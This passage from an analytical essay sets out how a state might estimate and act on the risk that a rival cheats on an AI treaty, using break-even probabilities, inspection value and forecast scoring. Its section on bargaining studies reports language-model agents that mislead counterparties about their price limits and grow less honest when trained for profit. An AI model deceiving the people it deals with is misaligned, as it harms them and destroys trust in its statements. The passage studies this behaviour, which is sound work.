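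A grain of truth isn't enough, either, if the parties don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of hide and seek who each believe that any departure from their routine would probably bring permanent ruin. One repeats a simple three-step pattern and the other always makes the same choice. Both could do better, but they never find out because neither experiments. A government convinced that one missed inspection would mean disaster is in a similar position.

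One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by credence, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly optimal strategy approaches 1. But the method requires every player to experiment. A can accept the risk of experimenting with quarterly declarations, but not the risk of an experiment that would let B take a decisive lead.

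A more modest precaution is for A to keep some credence that B fits none of the types on its list. Suppose A gives this possibility 5% and assumes that, if it is true, A can predict B's choices no better than a coin flip. If the best type on the list predicts each choice with 90% confidence but gets only 12 out of 20 right, A's credence that B is something else rises from 5% to about 95%. If that type gets 18 right, the credence falls to almost zero. A can learn from this that its model is wrong, but not what should replace it.

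### When one number is not justified

A might also doubt whether its evidence supports any single number. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, and economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity.

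Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a rational person may hold a set of probabilities instead of one. In the earlier example, A's starting probability was anywhere from 12% to 26%, depending on how likely the cap was to turn out shallow. If A has no good reason to prefer one value in that range, it can keep them all and apply Bayes' rule to each. After A accounts for the power lines, which have a likelihood ratio of 4, the range becomes 35% to 58%.

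Someone who holds a set of probabilities declines to choose a single starting distribution. This is different from having little data, because a beta distribution with small counts represents a short record and still gives a single probability for the next promise.

If the set of priors is too wide, A can't learn. A range from 0% to 100% stays the same whatever the likelihood ratio, because it includes priors arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%. For counted records, the statistician Peter Walley proposed fixing the weight of the prior, say at two observations, and letting its mean take any value. The range is then 0% to 100% with no record, 0% to 9.1% (2/22) after 20 kept promises, and 0% to about 2% after 100. However, A still has to choose the weight.

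Strangely, new evidence can also make a set of probabilities wider. Suppose A is sure that a hidden run is equally likely to be at the north site or the south site. An informant either always tells the truth or always lies, and A has no idea which. If the informant names the north site, the probability that the run is there equals the probability that the informant is truthful, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. A's credence has gone from exactly 50% to that whole range, and it would have done the same if the informant had named the south site. Someone who thought the informant was 50% likely to be truthful would have stayed at 50%.

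Bayesians' main objection to a range is that it can lead to bad decisions, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 using a pair of bets. In a version for the cap, an official whose range is 35% to 58% is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first costs him $10 if B is cheating and pays him $12 if it isn't. The second pays him $12 if B is cheating and costs him $10 if it isn't. Each bet looks bad at some values in his range, so he may turn both down, even though taking both would have earned him $2 whether or not B is cheating. Anyone with a single credence would have taken at least one of them, because the first is favourable below about 55% and the second above about 45%.

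Defenders of ranges answer that the official should consider the two bets together, so the problem may be his rule for choosing under a range rather than the range. They can also say that A's analysts would be claiming knowledge they don't have if they gave a precise 19%. Bayesians reply that the ends of the range are just as precise, and that nobody can explain why it should start at 12% rather than 11%.

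Whether A reports a single figure or a range can depend on where the uncertainty comes from. A has tested its sensors on allies, so it can defend a single false-alarm rate. It has no comparable record for a cap on training runs, and its analysts reached their figure of 19% by choosing a weight that they could just as well have set higher or lower. If a minister insists on one number, the analysts can give 19%, provided they also show the 12% and 26% figures and the assumption that separates them.

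## Acting on the estimate and checking its accuracy

### The break-even probability

Suppose A puts the probability that B will cheat at 10%. Whether A should sign depends on what it could gain and lose. Let G be A's gain if B keeps the agreement and L its loss if B cheats, both compared with having no agreement. If B cheats with probability p, signing is worth

(1 − p)G − pL

on average. This is positive when p is below G/(G + L), which is called the break-even probability.

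If G is 1 and L is 9, A has no reason to prefer signing to staying out when the probability of cheating is 10%, the break-even point. The same formula applies each year to the decision whether to stay, with G and L measured against leaving. In the earlier example, a year without an alarm lowered A's estimate to 2.3%, which makes staying worth 0.77. An alarm raised the estimate to 64%, which makes staying worth −5.4, so A should leave. L excludes harm that B has already done and that A can't undo by leaving.

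The limit depends on how bad things would be without an agreement. If A comes to expect a more dangerous race and lowers the value it assigns to having no agreement by 2, G rises to 3, L falls to 7, and the limit rises to 30%.

The formula also treats every agreement as a success unless B cheats. A's analysts earlier estimated a 10% chance of a hidden breach, a 60% chance that nothing would go wrong, and a 30% chance of withdrawals, mistakes and disputes. If those other failures leave A where it would have been without an agreement, signing is worth 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so A should not sign.

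A minister who can't put a figure on L can instead calculate how small it must be to justify signing. At an estimate of 2%, signing makes sense only if L is less than 49 times G, and the minister may be able to judge whether it is.

### Options between signing and leaving

Dividing an agreement into stages and stopping at the first breach raises the break-even probability. Suppose A splits the agreement into ten equal stages, each with a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.9, and always discovers a breach before the next stage begins. If B cheats in the first stage, A loses 0.9 instead of 9, and if B cheats later, A has already collected some of the gains. The break-even probability therefore rises from 10% to at least 1/1.9, or 53%. Shrinking the agreement doesn't help by itself, because if G and L both fall to a tenth, the break-even probability is still 10%.

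Stages suit promises that a state can carry out in parts, such as dismantling chips. They don't help if A discovers breaches late or if a single breach does all the damage. For example, if one secret training run gave B a decisive lead, A would lose the full 9 in whichever stage it happened. The last stage also shouldn't be much larger than the others, since a patient opportunist would wait until then to cheat.

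B could also leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if A catches a breach. With the payoffs used for the compliance condition, B gains 2 by cheating for a year. If A detects half of all breaches, a deposit of 4 cancels that gain even if B cares nothing about later years. If monitoring also raises false alarms in 10% of the years when B complies, the deposit must be 2/(0.5 − 0.1), or 5. An honest B then expects to lose 0.5 a year to false alarms and may refuse the terms. Paying forfeited deposits to A would reduce A's loss from cheating but also give A a reason to claim breaches that never happened.

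A can also prepare for a breach, for example by keeping its own laboratories ready to resume work. If this cuts L from 9 to 4, the limit rises from 10% to 20%. If the preparations also leave A 0.2 worse off whether or not B cheats, G falls to 0.8, L rises to 4.2, and the limit is 16%. B may mistake these preparations for plans to cheat, so A should explain them in advance and show B as much of them as it safely can.

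### What another inspection is worth

A can pay for more information before it decides. If A estimates a 10% chance that B will cheat, staying and leaving are both worth zero. Suppose A can buy a check that detects 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when B is complying, and that A will stay only if there is no alarm. There is an 85.5% chance that B is complying and there is no alarm, in which case A gains 1. There is a 2% chance that B is cheating and the check misses it, in which case A loses 9. The plan is worth 0.855 − 0.18 = 0.675, so A should pay up to that much for the check.

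If the check is silent, a second independent one of the same quality is worth only about 0.12, because A is already fairly confident.

An inspection is worth nothing to this decision if no result could change it. After an alarm, A's estimate is 64%. In the earlier example, inspectors who found nothing lowered it to 15%. That is a large drop, but 15% is still above the 10% limit, so A would leave whatever they found. Two such inspections could lower the estimate to about 2%, provided that their errors were independent, and the pair is worth about 0.29. A should therefore either plan for both or save its money. (These figures leave out deterrence, which can justify inspections that A expects to find nothing.)

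### Deciding with only a range

A's starting probability for the cap was between 12% and 26%. Every value in that range is above the 10% limit, so A can decide not to sign without settling on a number.

Now suppose preparations raise the limit to 20%, and ignore their cost. Signing is worth 0.40 if the true figure is 12% and −0.30 if it is 26%. Three common rules give different advice:

- Taking the average of 19% makes signing worth 0.05, so A signs.
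- Choosing the option with the better worst case means staying out, because signing could be worth −0.30 and staying out is worth zero.
- Choosing the option with the smaller possible regret means signing. If A signs and the figure is 26%, it does 0.30 worse than it could have done. If it stays out and the figure is 12%, it does 0.40 worse.

The worst-case rule looks the most careful only because we have fixed the value of having no agreement at zero. An uncontrolled race could turn out much worse than A expects, and a cautious minister should consider that worst case too.

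A may find it easier to identify the assumption on which the decision depends. The analysts gave shallow agreements a 5% risk of cheating and deep ones 40%, so the average risk is 20% when there is a 57% chance that the cap is shallow. A can then focus on judging whether that chance is above or below 57%, using B's chip orders as evidence.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where a breach counts as 1 and compliance as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten agreements a 10% chance of a breach, and one is breached. The score is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/10 = 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

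Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p.

But a score of 0.09 is unimpressive here, because repeating the overall rate of breaches would score just as well. Someone who gave 60% to the agreement that failed and 5% to each of the others would score 0.018. This second forecaster has better discrimination, the ability to tell which agreements will fail. The first forecaster had perfect calibration, which is the separate skill of stating probabilities that match how often the events occur.

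Ten agreements are too few to test calibration well. If the true risk were 30% for each, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing at most one breach. A Brier score also doesn't measure how much harm the errors caused. Forecasts of 9% and 11% have nearly the same score, but they lead to opposite decisions if the most risk you will accept is 10%.

### Officials in surveys and analysts at work

*The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analyses more than 60,000 judgments by roughly 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. By the formula above, those 90% judgments would score about 0.35, worse than saying 50% every time. If a similarly overconfident official told A that B was 90% likely to comply, the real chance of cheating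 might be nearer 42% than 10%.

Friedman also found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, too readily judging false statements to be true. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. But the officials were answering survey questions, so the results describe their intuitions rather than an agency's considered work.

Carefully prepared forecasts can be much more accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts, and two outside experts later judged the outcomes. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases and had a Brier score of 0.074. Using the overall frequency of the events as the forecast every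 time would have scored 0.240.

These analysts were underconfident. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and the gap was larger for questions that were harder or mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts towards the extremes, such as from 75% to 90%, reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Their correction also turned 90% into 100%, which A shouldn't copy, because no later evidence can revise a credence of 100%. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction.

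Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did so much better than the officials because having to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers made them careful. Managers reviewed each forecast, and colleagues often contributed. The analysts also chose what to forecast, but *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that scored 2,013 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

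The Canadian results are weak evidence that A's own analysts would be as accurate about cheating. One of the published examples is a forecast of whether certain countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Outsiders can usually see whether a war has begun, but a state that breaks the cap will try to hide the violation.

### Predicting betrayal in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy, also used in the contract experiments above, lets researchers compare what players say with what they do. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) covers 249 online games with 145,000 messages. The researchers found players who had helped each other for at least three seasons of the game before one attacked the other, and matched each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted. They then trained a program to tell the two apart from the messages alone.

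The program judged about 57% of seasons correctly, compared with 52% expected by chance. Players who were about to betray a friend wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and talked less about future plans than their victims did. If the program were equally accurate for both kinds of friendship, a warning from it would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and would raise a 10% estimated probability of betrayal only to 13%.

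The length of a friendship was more informative. The chance that it would end was 35% after two seasons of cooperation and 23% after ten or more. To isolate the effect of language, Niculae and colleagues removed this information by matching, but a player trying to avoid betrayal should use it.

Niculae and colleagues say that their program did better than the victims, who did not foresee the betrayal. That comparison is unfair to human players because the data include only victims who were still helping their betrayer. A player who foresaw an attack and struck first would not appear as a victim.

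Later researchers asked players to report lies themselves. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020), players in twelve games labeled their messages as lies or truths as they played, and marked about 5% of them as lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) covers 24 games that mixed humans with Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that negotiates in English. The humans marked the lies they told and the lies they suspected.

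The players were bad at spotting lies. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other humans, and only five of those 162 were lies. Humans told one another 45 deliberate lies, so the players apparently caught about one in nine. They suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as human ones, although the researchers detected more broken commitments from humans.

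Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to detect lies by looking at payoffs as well as words. When one player proposes a joint move, their program uses Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to calculate three things:

- how much the recipient would gain if the proposal were honest
- how much the recipient would lose if the proposer broke it
- how much the proposer would gain if the recipient went along with it

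A classifier combines these figures with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of them lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. Meta's language model Llama 3.1, given the message, the state of the board and the moves Cicero predicted, flagged 45.5% of all messages, and most of those flags were wrong.

The table shows how a flag from each of these judges should change a 5% credence that a message is a lie. The human figures come from different games, so they are only roughly comparable.

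| Judge | Share of lies flagged | Share of honest messages flagged | Credence in a lie after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 45% | 6% |
| Classifier using payoffs | 24% | 0.1% | 92% |

The 92% figure is based on only one false flag. Five would have lowered it to 70%. In a second test on a larger set of games, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the classifier's flags. The absence of a flag was weak evidence of honesty, because the classifier missed three-quarters of the lies. Two-thirds of the missed lies contained no explicit proposal for it to analyse.

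These results suggest that A should pay more attention to what B would gain from an offer than to how B phrases it. But Diplomacy has known rules and a visible board, and Cicero learned the value of a position from many games. Nobody has an equally good way to value positions in a treaty on AI. The players also expected lies, since betrayal is part of the game.

### How credulous are language models?

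A might let its own AI agent deal with B's. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether such agents are too credulous. Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum. In some trials both agents knew both limits, while in others one or both knew only their own limit and a range for the other's. Each model was tested in 320 trials, with up to six rounds of offers and messages in each.

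GPT-5.2 then scored the agents' honesty and credulity in the conversations from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Honesty measured how truthful an agent was about its own limit, and credulity measured how readily it accepted claims it couldn't check. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, meaning they mostly misled without lying outright. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity. When neither side knew the other's limit, credulity fell below 2 for four of the five models, so the agents tended to be more trusting when the other side had a greater advantage to exploit.

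The uninformed agents still got the better deals. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70% of the available gain as a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side's opening offers moved the price in its favour and that the other side's false claims weren't persuasive enough to move it back. A high credulity score therefore doesn't mean that an agent will lose money. It also doesn't measure how often the agent can tell a lie from the truth, which is what A most needs to know.

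The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. The trained sellers became less honest, and under one training method they pushed the average price so high that the untrained buyer made a loss. Buyers trained the same way became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. If A trains an agent to get good deals, it should therefore test separately whether the agent can judge the other side's honesty.

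The games were one-shot and used cheap goods, and a language model assigned all the scores. A shouldn't read these scores, or the trust scores described earlier, as probabilities.

### When successful cheating stays hidden

Calculating a Brier score requires knowing which agreements were broken, so undetected breaches can make the less accurate forecaster look better. Suppose B-like states break 10 of 100 agreements and inspectors discover five of the breaches. One forecaster gives every agreement a 10% chance of a breach, and another gives every agreement 5%. If the inspectors had found all ten breaches, the first forecaster would have scored 0.0900 and the second 0.0925, where lower is better. With only five found, the first scores 0.0500 and the second 0.0475.

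The error is worst for a forecaster who is good at recognising careful cheats. If she assigns a 90% probability to a breach that occurs but is never discovered, it is recorded as compliance and her Brier score is 0.81 instead of 0.01. An agency that promotes people by their scores would favour analysts who suspect only clumsy cheats.

A's own decisions also distort the record. If A leaves the agreement whenever its estimate is above 10%, it may never learn whether its estimates of 64% were right. If it responds to a high estimate with more inspections, B may drop its plan to cheat, and a forecast that was accurate when A made it will look like a false alarm.

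One remedy is to forecast an event that A will be able to observe, such as "inspectors will report a breach by the end of 2030". Ignoring false alarms, a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of cheating and a 50% chance that inspectors would detect it should say 5%. A can score this forecast but can't use the score to check the two estimates separately, because someone who saw a 5% chance of cheating and thought detection was certain would also say 5%.

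A could also investigate a few randomly chosen agreements much more thoroughly and score forecasts on those alone. Picking suspicious cases instead would overstate how often counterparties cheat. A could wait for evidence from defectors and archives, but Western governments needed seventeen years to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Or A could test its analysts where someone knows the truth, as in the game Diplomacy or in exercises where an ally hides a mock breach. None of these methods can show exactly how accurate the analysts would be about a determined state.

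Vague forecasts cause a similar problem even when nobody is hiding anything. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event clearly enough for the experts to say whether it had happened. Giving those forecasts partial scores raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

### Judging someone else's estimate

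A minister who receives a figure from an analyst, an ally or an AI agent will rarely have time to repeat the work, but can ask:

1. What event does the figure refer to, over what period, and who would decide whether it had happened?
2. What was the estimate before the latest evidence, and which past cases did it come from?
3. How likely would the main pieces of evidence be if the counterparty were complying?
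4. Do any of the reports or sensors share a source, or a weakness that a cheat could exploit?
5. Which single assumption would change the figure most, and would changing it move the figure across the break-even probability?
6. How have the estimator's past forecasts scored compared with simply repeating the overall rate, and how many of the outcomes does anyone really know?
7. Would the estimator benefit if the minister believed a higher or a lower figure?
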